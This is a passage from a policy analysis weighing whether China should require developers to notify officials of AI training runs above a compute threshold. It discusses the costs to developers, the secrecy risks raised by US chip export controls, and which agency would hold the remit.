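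The United States briefly had a similar reporting duty for training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report planned and ongoing training of very large models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A Chinese threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered V3. It would have exempted all ordinary fine-tuning, as well as a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It would affect few companies. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues), a draft report with authors from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, counts 15 organisations based in China that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count is a rough guide because it leaves out companies that keep their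 weights private and uses total parameters, not active ones. But if 20 organisations each started three runs above the threshold a year, officials would receive 60 notices, fewer than the model filings they now complete in a month and a half.

The burden on developers would depend mostly on whether officials could refuse to let training go ahead. Writing a notice might take a day. If a developer had to wait two months for approval, 2,048 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $5.9 million, slightly more than the chip time for V3's entire training. Developers could put the chips to other uses while they waited, which would reduce the loss, but they would still have good reason to resist a permit requirement, and much less reason to resist a notice.

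Secrecy is a much stronger objection here than to the extra fields. American politicians are trying to close China's remaining routes to advanced chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign companies rent over the internet, including for some kinds of AI training. That month a House committee also backed a bill that would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block licences for chip exports to China, according to Merits & Tree. A Chinese developer that told officials about a cluster it rented in Malaysia could lose access to it if the disclosure leaked.

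Officials could reduce the risk by asking only for planned compute and the country or province. But they couldn't check cloud invoices or electricity use without knowing the supplier or the site. They could instead ask for those details only when a notice looked doubtful, which would limit the number of sensitive documents but give a dishonest developer time to prepare.

The exemption in Article 2 of the Interim Measures makes the objection about the CAC's remit nearly decisive, at least for the CAC. The seven agencies that issued the Measures could amend that article, but a national AI law would be a much firmer basis for the duty. The planning commission or the industry ministry could also receive the notice instead of the CAC.

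A city that subsidises computing power could try the idea more easily by making notice of large training runs a condition of the money, just as Hangzhou attaches a token threshold to its reward for base models. Hangzhou also published a draft AI regulation for comment in July 2026, which includes risk assessment and emergency measures. Jernite and colleagues point out that local rules can't contradict national ones, but a condition on a subsidy doesn't have to override the Article 2 exemption, because a company can turn the money down. The companies with the most chips of their own would be most likely to do so.
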